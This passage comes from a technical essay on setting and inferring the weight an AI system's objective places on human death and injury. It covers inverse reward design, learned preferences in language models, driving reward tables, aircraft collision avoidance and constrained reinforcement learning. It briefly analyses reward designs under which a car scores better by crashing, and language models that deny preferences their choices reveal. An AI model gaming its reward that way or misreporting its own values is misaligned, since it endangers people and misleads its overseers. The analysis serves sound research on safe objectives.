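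This method works well for features that vary in the recordings, but careful demonstrators almost never cause a death. Suppose each recorded choice is between a safe run and a fatal one that scores 10 points better on everything else, with β = 1. The formula gives a 99.995% chance of the safe run if D is 20, and practically 100% if D is 1,000. A thousand safe choices have a probability of about 96% if D is 20 and nearly 100% if D is 1,000, so they barely help to distinguish the two values. Raising D never makes the fit to such data worse. The recordings therefore set a lower bound on D but no upper bound, and the researcher's prior assumptions determine the final number.

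An upper bound has to come from risks that people accept. If the driver refuses to lose 60 seconds for the same 1 in 10 million reduction, D is at most 600 million seconds, or about 167,000 hours. But the recording shows only that the driver took the faster road and nobody died, so the researcher has to estimate the risk from crash statistics or a simulator and assume that the driver knew it.

If the driver was wrong about the risk, the weight inferred from their choice will be wrong too. A driver who believed that the slower route cut the risk by 1 in a million has shown a D of at least 10 million seconds, not 100 million. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, because someone who speeds without realizing how dangerous it is looks like someone who cares little about death. A car that uses the resulting low D but estimates risks accurately will take risks that this driver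 would refuse if they knew the real odds. Asking drivers how dangerous they think each road is would help to separate beliefs from weights, but it brings back the difficulties of surveys.

### Reading the designer's weights as evidence

Designers choose weights too, usually because a system with those weights behaves well in the settings they have in mind. The inverse reward design method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues uses this to estimate the weights a designer really wants. It assumes that a designer with true weights w* writes down weights w with probability

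P(w | w*) ∝ e^(β × true reward)

where "true reward" means the expected reward, according to w*, of the behaviour that w produces in the training setting. β now measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. One approximation treats the robot's behaviour in training as if it were β human demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

In the burning building from earlier sections, the rescue robot with D = 1,000 and c = 1 per minute takes the corridor, as it would with any D below 1,100. Suppose the designer also trained it in a second building, where a risky route avoids 6 minutes of smoke but adds a 1% chance of death. The robot takes the safer route there, as it would with any D above 600. If the designer was happy with both choices, the true D is probably between 600 and 1,100.

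The 2017 experiments used a grid world whose designer had considered dirt, grass and a target, but not lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the written weights literally could drive through the lava. Many different weights on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot with inverse reward design sampled plausible weights, planned for the worst of them and avoided the lava. The task became much harder when the robot relied on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the three familiar types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

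The worst-case planning matters because a robot that maximises its expected reward behaves as if the average of the plausible weights were correct. But it also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this includes a giant pot of gold. When D is the uncertain weight, the worst case is the highest D in the sample, so the robot would refuse almost any risk of death, like the ambulance that never leaves its garage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask the designer further questions.

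Two follow-up papers relaxed the requirements on the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer sets separate weights for each training environment, and the algorithm combines them into one estimate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be one the designer could have chosen. The algorithm can therefore consider a penalty for death even if the designer had no way to write one.

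Inverse reward design can still infer the wrong preferences when someone chose a weight for a reason other than how bad they consider the harm. It assumes that the designer expected the robot to plan nearly optimally. The engineer in the first section cut D from 1,000 to 50 because a clumsy robot wouldn't learn otherwise. The algorithm would infer that the engineer accepts the trades a competent robot makes at D = 50.

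### Comparing pairs of runs

People can also judge runs they would never produce themselves, including simulated crashes. A rater sees two runs and picks the better one. A neural network learns a reward for each step from these choices. The probability that the rater picks run A follows the logistic formula above, with β = 1 and each run's total learned reward as its score. This is a Bradley–Terry model.

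Adding fatal runs doesn't by itself give an upper bound on D, because raters will choose almost any non-fatal run over a fatal one, however long the non-fatal run lasts. To reveal an upper bound, raters would have to accept some risk of death, for example by preferring a 1% chance of death to an hour of smoke. Recordings of single runs don't offer that choice because they show what happened but not how likely it was.

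Long-delayed harm is also hard to show to the person making the choices. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a setup in which the designer compares partial runs up to a fixed maximum length. If the runs last one minute and smoke kills someone after an hour, the designer judges the exposure without seeing the death.

### Training a car on ethical judgements

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used comparisons of this kind to train a system for driving emergencies. In each of 200 written scenarios, a collision is unavoidable and the car must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The reward has three terms:

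R = 0.3 × base + 0.7 × learned + λ × explicit

The base term encodes safety constraints, and the learned term comes from human comparisons. The explicit term encodes an ethical theory. It is off by default (λ = 0), and researchers can switch it on (λ = 1) to study its effect. The utilitarian version subtracts points in proportion to the number of people injured. The Kantian version subtracts 100 points if the car swerves into a pedestrian, a penalty meant to outweigh any possible gain.

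The researchers limit the learned term to between −3 and 3 before multiplying it by 0.7, so it can separate two actions by at most 4.2 points, whether they differ by one death or ten. Human judgement may therefore be less dominant than the 0.7 weight suggests.

They judged the system's choices against a rulebook. Under the utilitarian rules, the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. With human feedback, the system chose it in 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the feedback and trained the system on the environment's own reward, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. In the Kantian setting, the correct action was always to stay on course, so this setting served only as a check on the software. The system learned to stay on course reliably.

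Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the system learned this preference faithfully. The evidence for this is weak, partly because there were only two raters, both from a college population. The system trained on feedback sometimes swerved right but never left, even though swerving left was correct in half of the scenarios. People who dislike redirecting harm would have no obvious reason to object only to swerving left. The researchers also report that the learned reward overfitted to noise in the ratings, which could explain the low accuracy without any moral preference. The comparison does show that a system can keep scoring highly on its learned reward while doing badly by a designer's standard. It can't be used to estimate D/c, because every scenario is a single decision with no duration.

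### Exchange rates between lives in language models

Researchers have applied the same mathematics to language models, which can answer thousands of comparisons cheaply. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two states of the world, asked a model which it preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, because models often favour one position. They then fitted a score with an average μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

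P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which closely resembles the logistic curve. Among 23 models, larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

To compare lives, they varied how many people from each group an outcome saved and fitted a curve for each group:

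U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Weights inferred this way from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, make one Japanese life worth roughly 10 American lives, and one atheist's life worth roughly 10 Christian lives. When someone asks the model directly, it may answer that it has no such preferences.

These ratios are sensitive to errors in the estimates. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in their b values. A difference of 2.3a therefore gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and an error of 0.7a in that difference doubles or halves the ratio. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life saved to 2 also adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. In an objective function with a fixed D per death, the second increase is worth a thousand times more, so no single D matches these answers.

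Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores correlated strongly across seven languages and several changes of wording, labels and context. But high correlations mainly show that the pattern of scores is stable. If every gap between countries shrank by half, the old and new scores would correlate perfectly, but a ratio of 10 to 1 would fall to about 3 to 1. The question also leaves open whether the people in the rejected option will die, so a model could be judging which piece of news is better instead of deciding whom to save.

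*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that GPT-4o ranked the 11 countries unequally on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The paper concludes that the forced choices mostly reflect how the researchers asked the question. A defender of the original method could reply that an indifferent model should split its forced choices evenly when each pair is shown in both orders, and GPT-4o didn't. Both results are compatible with GPT-4o slightly favouring some countries only when the options are otherwise equal. That tendency wouldn't lead it to let ten people die to save one.

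The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies forced choices to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but it doesn't update the figures for lives. Its questions are about which countries a model trusts more or would like to see gain influence. Its scores measure the odds of a country being chosen, so a 400-point gap means that a model picks the higher-ranked country about ten times as often as the lower-ranked one, not that it values that country's people ten times as much.

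### Preferences that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the method on seven newer models and tested whether the preferences affect anything else. The outcomes included saving lives that differed by nationality, religion or species. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the preferences were again consistent.

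The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the work won, either one the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7–53.6%), which is not distinguishable from chance. Other prompts did change the quality of the work. Work written under an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, and work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% against work with no stated cause.

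This is good evidence that the models don't work harder to save the lives they rank higher, but weaker evidence about systems that allocate help. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave their highest-scoring answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. When a language model decides which of two patients gets the only ambulance, the task is much more like answering those questions than like writing a better essay.

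## Weights in driving and aircraft collision avoidance

Published designs for automated cars rarely have a separate penalty for death. Most of them penalise collisions, and some also estimate how badly each collision would hurt someone. Aircraft collision avoidance systems use one penalty for coming too close to another aircraft and another for alerting the pilots, and engineers tune both in simulation.

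### Google's example magnitudes

The Google patent from 2014 that Goodall described, in which a car weighs the risk of moving against the better view it would gain, is by Lombrozo and Teller (2014), *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*. In one example a truck blocks the car's view, and the cycling news site road.cc reports these magnitudes:

| Bad event | Risk magnitude |
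|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 |
| Head-on crash with another car | 20,000 |
| The car hits a pedestrian | 100,000 |

Suppose moving over adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a head-on crash and a 1 in a million chance of hitting a pedestrian. The risk cost is then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Lombrozo and Teller received a second patent with the same title in 2015. In its first claim, the car acts only if the risk cost is below a threshold that depends on the expected gain in information. Otherwise it adjusts the manoeuvre, perhaps by moving over less, and recalculates. Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, received another patent with this title in 2022.

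The magnitudes only demonstrate the method, as road.cc points out, and aren't evidence of the weights in any car on the road. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues use a related idea to direct a car's laser scanner towards places such as crosswalks, where missing something would have the worst consequences.

Each magnitude applies to an event regardless of its consequences. Hitting a pedestrian counts as 100,000 at both walking speed and 70 km/h, so braking doesn't reduce the penalty if the car can't avoid the pedestrian. For braking to reduce it, the designer has to estimate how badly the pedestrian would be injured.

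### From a collision to an injury

The usual model multiplies two probabilities:

Risk = (probability of a collision) × (probability of injury if it happens)

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) estimates the probability of a collision in two stages. It first checks whether the outlines of the car and another road user would overlap on their expected paths. If they would, it measures the distance between the two in units of the prediction's uncertainty, and a distance of d gives a probability of e^(−d²/2), which is 61% at one unit and 1% at three. If they wouldn't, the probability is zero. A car that plans to pass a wobbling cyclist with ten centimetres to spare therefore assigns the manoeuvre no risk, and no harm weight can correct this.

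The second probability depends mainly on how much a road user's speed changes in the collision. For road user A, hit by B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (relative speed at impact)

where m is mass. The lighter party therefore has the larger change. A logistic curve turns it into a harm score between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(4.457 − 0.177Δv − a))

The term a, which adjusts for the area struck, is 0.244 for the side and −0.431 for the rear. Li and Okhrin don't state the unit of speed, but metres per second gives plausible results.

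Suppose a 1,500 kg car crosses a junction at 10 m/s and a 2,000 kg vehicle hits its side at a right angle at 15 m/s. The relative speed is 18 m/s and the car's speed changes by 10.3 m/s, so H is 0.084 for its occupant. If the car were hit from behind with the same change of speed, H would be 0.045. If it were hit from the side with twice the change of speed, H would be 0.36. If the original collision has a 1% chance of happening, the occupant's risk is 0.00084.

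A designer needs to know which injury this number refers to before using it in an objective, and Li and Okhrin don't specify that either. If H is the probability of a serious injury, its weight is 0.105 × D under the official US fraction. If H is the probability of death, its weight is D, almost ten times as much.

For pedestrians, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use separate curves for death and for serious injury, which an earlier study had fitted to real accidents. With impact speed V and age A, the probability of death is

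P = 1 / (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012V² − 0.0525A))

The second curve has the same form, with 2.9893, 0.0013 and 0.0286. Its label, KSI, usually stands for "killed or seriously injured". The curves give these results if V is in km/h, which again is the plausible unit:

| Impact speed | Death, age 40 | Death or serious injury, age 40 | Death, age 80 | Death or serious injury, age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
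| 30 km/h | 0.7% | 34% | 5.7% | 62% |
| 50 km/h | 4.8% | 80% | 29% | 93% |
| 70 km/h | 47% | 99% | 88% | Over 99% |

A designer can combine the curves with the official weights. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, the expected harm is 0.048 deaths plus 0.105 × 0.755 for serious injuries, or 0.127 deaths in total. At 30 km/h the total is 0.042 deaths. Driving 100 metres at the lower speed takes 4.8 seconds longer. If one death is weighted the same as 37.7 million minutes of local travel, a car with one traveller should slow down when its chance of hitting the pedestrian exceeds about 1 in 40 million. If the objective counted only deaths, the threshold would be about 1 in 19 million. These figures assume that a collision is equally likely at both speeds and that "serious" means the same on both injury scales.

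Using the wrong injury curve can offset a carefully chosen weight. Li and Okhrin list one set of coefficients for all road users. For a 75 kg pedestrian hit from the side by a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h, their formula gives a harm of 0.13, whereas the pedestrian curve gives a 40-year-old an 80% chance of death or serious injury. If their harm value refers to injuries of similar severity, the formula puts the pedestrian's harm at about a sixth of its real size.

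Gamerdinger and colleagues built their score to test whether a car's sensors miss dangerous objects, and it would make a poor driving objective. It assigns a severity of 0.8 to 1 if death is more likely than not, and 0.4 to 0.8 if only serious injury is. The 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h scores 0.64, and the 80-year-old hit at 70 km/h scores 0.95. The 80-year-old is 18 times as likely to die, but the severity score is only 1.5 times as high.

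### Worst moments and sums over time

Li and Okhrin's car plans up to two seconds ahead, and for each other road user it counts only the highest risk in each plan. Within one plan, driving dangerously close to a cyclist for two seconds therefore counts the same as doing so for an instant. Duration still has some effect, because the car keeps making new plans and their penalties add up.

Each plan gets a score, where lower is better, with three equally weighted parts: the average risk across road users, the average difference between their risks, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. The second part is meant to distribute risk fairly, but it can reward making someone worse off. Suppose a cyclist's risk is 0.08 and the car passenger's is 0.02. The average is 0.05 and the difference is 0.06, so the first two parts total 0.11. A plan that raises the passenger's risk to 0.04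 without lowering the cyclist's reduces that total to 0.10.

A separate reward gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. These penalties are the same whether or not anyone dies. Only the risk cost reflects severity, and the car learns to keep the expected total of that cost below a limit.

In 75 test scenarios based on recorded traffic, the car that accounted for everyone's risk imposed an average risk of 0.071 on others under the strictest limit. A version that accounted only for its own risk imposed 0.099, and one with no penalty for risk imposed 0.398. The first car also faced less risk itself than the second (0.029 against 0.041), but under the loosest limit the second faced less (0.025 against 0.031). The risks varied widely between scenarios. Li and Okhrin calculated them with the same formulas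 they used in training, so the test can't reveal errors in those formulas.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) define risk as expected collision severity. They add it up over every step of the plan, with less weight on later steps, instead of counting only the worst moment. Longer exposure therefore raises the total, but only within the planning horizon, which is two seconds in their illustrated examples.

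Both designs average risk over the road users nearby. In Tolksdorf and colleagues' objective function, this protects each person less as traffic grows, because the car weighs the average risk against its own travel efficiency. A cyclist's risk counts in full if they are the only other road user, but only a tenth as much if nine other people are nearby and in no danger. The car will then accept ten times the risk to the cyclist to save the same amount of time. Adding the risks instead of averaging them would avoid this.

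### A hierarchy of objectives

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, arrange a car's objectives in levels and multiply the weight by 0.25 from one level to the next. Progress and risk have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. Breaking a traffic rule subtracts 1 point per step. If the car arrives, crashes or leaves the road, the episode ends and only the final reward counts for that step:

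- 50 points for arriving, or 25 if the car is too far from the centre of its lane
- −50 for leaving the road
- −25 to −50 for a collision, depending on the car's speed

Braking before an unavoidable impact reduces the collision penalty. But the penalty depends only on the car's own speed, so a stationary car loses the minimum of 25 points even if a truck hits it at high speed. The penalty has no separate term for death or injury. The car's top speed is 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

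Risk subtracts up to 1 point at every step, so the penalty for the fastest collision equals that for 50 steps at maximum risk, and the penalty for the slowest equals that for 25. Adding the risk term reduced collisions from 35.5% to 19.6% of test runs in light traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the heaviest. The share of runs in which the car left the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3% in light traffic and from zero to 12.8% in the heaviest, so part of the improvement came from the car leaving the road instead of colliding.

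Abouelazm and colleagues don't penalise a car for running out of time, because they don't want it to crash into an obstacle to escape the penalties for waiting behind it. But their driving-style term subtracts 0.125 points per step from a stationary car for being below the desired speed. Without discounting, a car that waits for 200 steps loses as many points as it would in a slow crash. If an episode can last longer than that, the car still has an incentive to crash.

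### A complete weight table

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, publish all the weights of a car whose passengers can choose between driving styles. Its core reward applies whatever style they choose:

| Event or measurement | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +20 |
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25, with 0.1 more at a junction |
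| Braking for an obstacle ahead | +2.75 |
| Collision | −5, and −0.1 per unit of impact acceleration |
| End of the episode | −5 |
| Needless idling | −3.5 |
| Entering another lane | −2 |
| Driving off the road | −1.2 |
| Speeding | −0.3 per unit above the limit |
| Oscillating steering | −0.2 |
| Abrupt steering or throttle changes | −0.6 or −0.4 per unit |
| Distance from the lane centre or route | −0.15 or −0.33 per unit |
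| Wrong heading | −0.011 per unit |

There is also a reward for progress between waypoints. A multiplier of 1.7 increases the penalty for some collisions, but the note beside it suggests these are collisions with the surroundings, such as walls, not with vehicles. Pedestrians, injuries and deaths have no weights of their own.

The car makes ten decisions a second and loses 35 points for each second it idles. It loses about 10 points for a gentle collision with another vehicle, including 5 for ending the episode, so it loses more by idling for three steps, or 0.3 seconds. Even a collision with an impact acceleration of 100 m/s² loses it 20 points, as much as 0.6 seconds of idling. An episode can continue for 200 steps without progress, so idling penalties could reach 700 points. A car that would otherwise stay stuck would score far better by crashing, just as the robot in the earlier example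 scored better when the trapped person died.

The idling penalty probably didn't have that effect in most situations, because a moving car can get more reward by driving on, and the reward for braking partly offsets the penalty. The published results don't show whether any car crashed to stop idling. The best version completed 57% of its route on average.

Ending an episode at the first collision also gives no weight to what the car does next, so the objective can't teach the car to stay still afterwards. Koopman (2024), a specialist in automated car safety, discusses a crash in which another car hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then moved with the pedestrian beneath it. He argues that it should not have moved, and that it should have been more cautious before the crash because the first impact was easy to predict.

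### Sharing risk between passengers and others

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested how three objectives divide risk between a car and other road users. The egoistic objective minimises the car's own risk, the altruistic one minimises everyone else's, and the collective one minimises the average of the two. Across 683 simulated scenarios, the collective car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than the egoistic one and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, with equal or lower total risk. The altruistic car had the highest total risk because it took on so much itself.

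Their model also accounts for how well others can predict the car. The collective car merged into a narrow gap when nearby drivers could predict it well and waited for a wider one when they couldn't. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the level of uncertainty by hand, and the other vehicles didn't react to the car. The simulation therefore shows how the objective redistributes risk but doesn't test how real drivers would respond.

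The exact weight on passengers often matters less than people might expect. Suppose a car will hit a 40-year-old pedestrian at 50 km/h unless it brakes hard, but if it does, the vehicle behind will hit it and change its speed by 5 m/s. The occupant's H is 0.018 if the car brakes, while the pedestrian has an 80% chance of death or serious injury if it doesn't. If both figures describe similar injuries, a designer would have to value the occupant about 45 times as highly as the pedestrian for the car not to brake.

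Total harm can be low even when its distribution is unacceptable. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a thought experiment in which automated cars cut annual road deaths in the US from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. An objective with the same D for every death rates this as a 75% improvement.

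Koopman proposes that automated cars should not increase any group's risk and should take extra care to protect vulnerable groups. He also argues that good overall statistics don't excuse negligent driving, just as a careful driver has no right to run a red light. The rule against increasing any group's risk would reject the outcome in the thought experiment, but it could also block a change that saves thousands of people while slightly raising the risk for one group. Its effect also depends on how designers define the groups, because if the groups are small enough, almost any change increases the risk for one of them. The rule seems most useful for broad groups, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who don't benefit from the car's trip.

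### Setting lives against each other

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017. They put human life above animals and property. In unavoidable accidents, they forbid any distinction by personal features such as age or sex, and they forbid offsetting victims against one another. However, the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and it said that those who create mobility risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A 2021 German law also forbids automated cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics when they can't avoid endangering someone.

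These rules rule out using QALYs to decide whom a car hits, but giving everyone the same D doesn't guarantee compliance. Suppose a car must hit either a 40-year-old or an 80-year-old at 50 km/h. The pedestrian curve gives 0.048 expected deaths for the 40-year-old and 0.29 for the 80-year-old, so the car hits the younger person because of age, even though both lives have the same weight. As with the motorcyclist's helmet, a designer could withhold age from the calculation, or use it only to decide how much room to give people in ordinary traffic.

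Whether a car may hit one person to save five is less clear. A car that minimises D × (expected deaths) at the moment of a crash trades some victims' lives for others', which the rules forbid. But the same formula can reduce everyone's risk in advance, through lower speeds and longer following distances, which the commission allows. Separating routine driving from emergencies, as suggested for the VSL, would reconcile the prohibition with the permission.

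### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots about nearby aircraft and tell them whether to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration led its development as a successor to TCAS II, whose designers had written its alerting rules by hand. For ACAS X, engineers assign costs to events, and a computer works out in advance which advice has the lowest expected cost in each situation. The largest cost is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Smaller costs apply to alerting the pilots and to strengthening or reversing an earlier instruction.

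The ratio between these weights determines how early the system warns pilots. Suppose a near collision has a weight of 1, an alert has a weight of 0.01, and an alert prevents 90% of near collisions. The system should then alert when the chance of a near collision exceeds 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. If an alert has a weight of 0.001, the threshold falls to 0.11%, and pilots get many more warnings, most of them unnecessary.

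Engineers choose a set of weights, compute the system's advice and simulate large numbers of encounters generated from models of recorded air traffic. They then compare the rates of near collisions and alerts with their targets and with the rates for TCAS II. They can raise the weight on alerts if the system alerts too often, or lower it if too many near collisions remain. They repeat this until both rates are acceptable. Pilots and air traffic experts also review the advice.

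The costs are therefore tuning settings and don't measure how bad a death is. Official values would give very different costs. At $13.7 million per death, a collision that kills 100 people is a loss of $1.37 billion. An alert that costs $1,000 in fuel and disruption and always prevents the collision is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeds about 1 in 1.4 million. But pilots who receive constant false warnings may stop following them, and the alerts could then prevent fewer collisions. A higher alert cost can account for this effect, though it understates the value of the lives at risk if read as a judgement of that value.

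This method puts the judgement about harm in the targets instead of the weights, so regulators and pilots can discuss it in terms of the number of near collisions and alerts. A carmaker could do the same with deaths, serious injuries and delays, but it would need separate targets for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Tuning to a single target for total deaths could allow the outcome in the school-crosswalk example.

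## Limits, priority rules and extra weight on harm caused

The engineers behind ACAS X adjust its penalty weights by hand until near collisions and alerts are both rare enough in simulation. A designer can instead set the target as a limit and let an algorithm find the weight that meets it. Some designers also rank death above every lesser harm, or give extra weight to harm that the system itself causes.

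### Limits on harm

A constrained decision problem separates the task from the harm. The system has a reward function for the task and a cost function for the harm. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

expected cost ≤ d

If the cost is 1 for every step in an unsafe state, the limit d is the number of unsafe steps allowed per episode. If the cost is 1 for a death and 0 otherwise, d is the highest acceptable probability of death.

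*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this as the standard way to state safety requirements. Its main argument is that designers can't work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how much the right penalty varies between tasks. It tested fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 per unit of cost in five simulated tasks and looked for the largest that left the system with more than 75% of its unpenalised reward. That penalty was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

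### How the algorithm finds the price

The usual method attaches a price m, called a multiplier, to each unit of cost. The system trains on its reward minus m × cost. After each round, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit and updates the price:

new m = max(0, old m + η × (average cost − d))

η sets how fast the price moves. With a limit of 25 unsafe steps and η = 0.01, m rises by 0.15 after a round that averages 40 unsafe steps and falls by 0.05 after one that averages 20. In theory, it settles where the best policy just meets the limit, or at zero if the system would meet the limit anyway. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method is certain to reach the best policy given unlimited data, because the constrained problem and its priced version have the same optimum.

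Once the multiplier has settled, it is a harm weight. In the burning building from earlier sections, the corridor saves 11 minutes of smoke but raises the chance of death from 1% to 2%. If the designer drops D and instead limits the chance of death to 1.5%, the best policy is to take each route half the time. Mixing the routes is best only when they score the same, which happens at this building's threshold of 1,100, so the limit has set D to 1,100 without anyone choosing that number. Any limit between 1% and 2% gives the same multiplier. A looser limit gives a multiplier of zero, and with a stricter one the multiplier rises forever because no route complies.

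Separate limits can therefore give different weights to the same harm. In the second building from the section on inferred weights, the riskier route avoids only 6 minutes of smoke for the extra 1% risk, so a 1.5% limit there would set D to 600 if the two routes again carried risks of 1% and 2%. The robot could then take 0.1 percentage points more risk in the first building and 0.1 less in the second, which would spare people half a minute of smoke on average for the same expected number of deaths. With a single D, or one limit for both buildings together, the robot would make this change automatically.

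### Violations during training

The multiplier reacts late because it accumulates past violations, so it is still high after the cost has dropped below the limit. The system then stays too cautious until the multiplier falls, and the violations can start again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced these swings by adding two terms to the update, one for the current excess over the limit and one for how fast the cost is changing. The method gave the best results on Safety Gym at the time.

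*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) describes a typical course of training. At first, the system followed power demand closely but violated its temperature constraints. As the multipliers grew, it began to meet the constraints, and it ended with fewer violations than versions with fixed multipliers.

Those early violations matter if the system trains in the real world. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that multiplier methods don't guarantee zero violations during learning, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions. The problem is worse for deaths, because the multiplier rises only after the system has exceeded the limit. A robot that trained among people would have to kill some of them to learn how heavily to weight death, so the method needs a good simulator.

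When several robots share one budget, it may also be unclear which of them caused the cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the cost among the robots and their decisions when it trains their policies, but uses the total to update the multiplier.

### What a budget leaves free

Suppose the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. One policy earns 100 points with no unsafe steps, and another earns 100.1 points with 25. Both meet the limit, so the system chooses the second policy and puts someone in danger for 25 steps to gain a tenth of a point. The limit puts no penalty on the first 25 steps, and no reward can justify a higher average. A penalty of 0.01 per unsafe step would reverse the choice, because the second policy would then score 99.85. A designer can therefore keep a small per-step penalty c in the reward and use the limit as a ceiling.

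An average also hides how the unsafe steps are distributed:

| Measure | 25 unsafe steps in every episode | 2,500 in one episode out of 100, otherwise none |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe steps | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of any unsafe step | 100% | 1% |
| Chance of 50 or more | 0% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

A limit of 25 on the expected number of unsafe steps accepts both patterns. A 1% limit on the chance of any unsafe step accepts only the rare long exposure, which is probably the more dangerous pattern. A 0.5% limit on the chance of 50 or more unsafe steps rejects the long exposure, but steps past 50 in an episode don't count, so 5,000 are no worse than 51. Ray and colleagues also mention limits on the average over the worst episodes, which do count those steps. For one person's death, the expected number equals the probability, so a limit on one is also a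 limit on the other.

All of these measures score 25 isolated unsafe steps the same as 25 in a row. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure that separates them, the expected length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. It is 1 for the isolated steps and 25 for the steps in a row. Like the gas-burner rule, this measure suits harms that subside during breaks in exposure.

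A designer may also want a limit to hold in every state, not just over a whole episode. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single multiplier works poorly for this. A multiplier large enough for the most dangerous state would make the system too cautious in the others.

Critics object that limits don't solve the problem, since someone still has to define the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can reuse a separate list of things not to do. A cost for striking a human applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. This is a good reason to define harm separately from the reward, but it doesn't help designers choose d.

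### Death above everything else

A priority rule ranks options by their probability of death and uses lesser harms only to break ties. It appeals to people who reject any trade-off between lives and other things, as some survey respondents do.

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, build such an ordering from ordinary penalties. Each level is C times as large as the one below:

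| Behaviour | Penalty | With r = 0.1 and C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | r | 0.1 |
| Step through a bad region | C × r | 10 |
| Step through the worst kind of region | C² × r | 1,000 |
| Ending in a bad place | C² × r | 1,000 |
| Ending in the worst way | C³ × r | 100,000 |

C has to exceed the number of steps in the longest detour the robot could need. If no detour takes more than 99 steps, the robot loses at most 9.9 points on a detour, which is less than it loses in a single step through a bad region. It loses 990 points in 99 steps through bad regions, which is less than it loses in one step through the worst kind. The robot therefore accepts any amount of a lesser harm to avoid a greater one.

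The proofs assume that the result of every action is certain. Leahy and colleagues say this assumption is easy to relax in practice, and their method worked in grid worlds and a physics simulation. The penalties made learning harder, so the team introduced them only after the robot could reach its goals.

However, the ordering fails when outcomes are uncertain. If the worst ending is a death, a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected penalty of 0.1 points, the same as one ordinary step. The robot would accept that risk to save two steps. The hierarchy then acts as a weighted sum with large ratios, and it needs the kind of minimum penalty discussed earlier.

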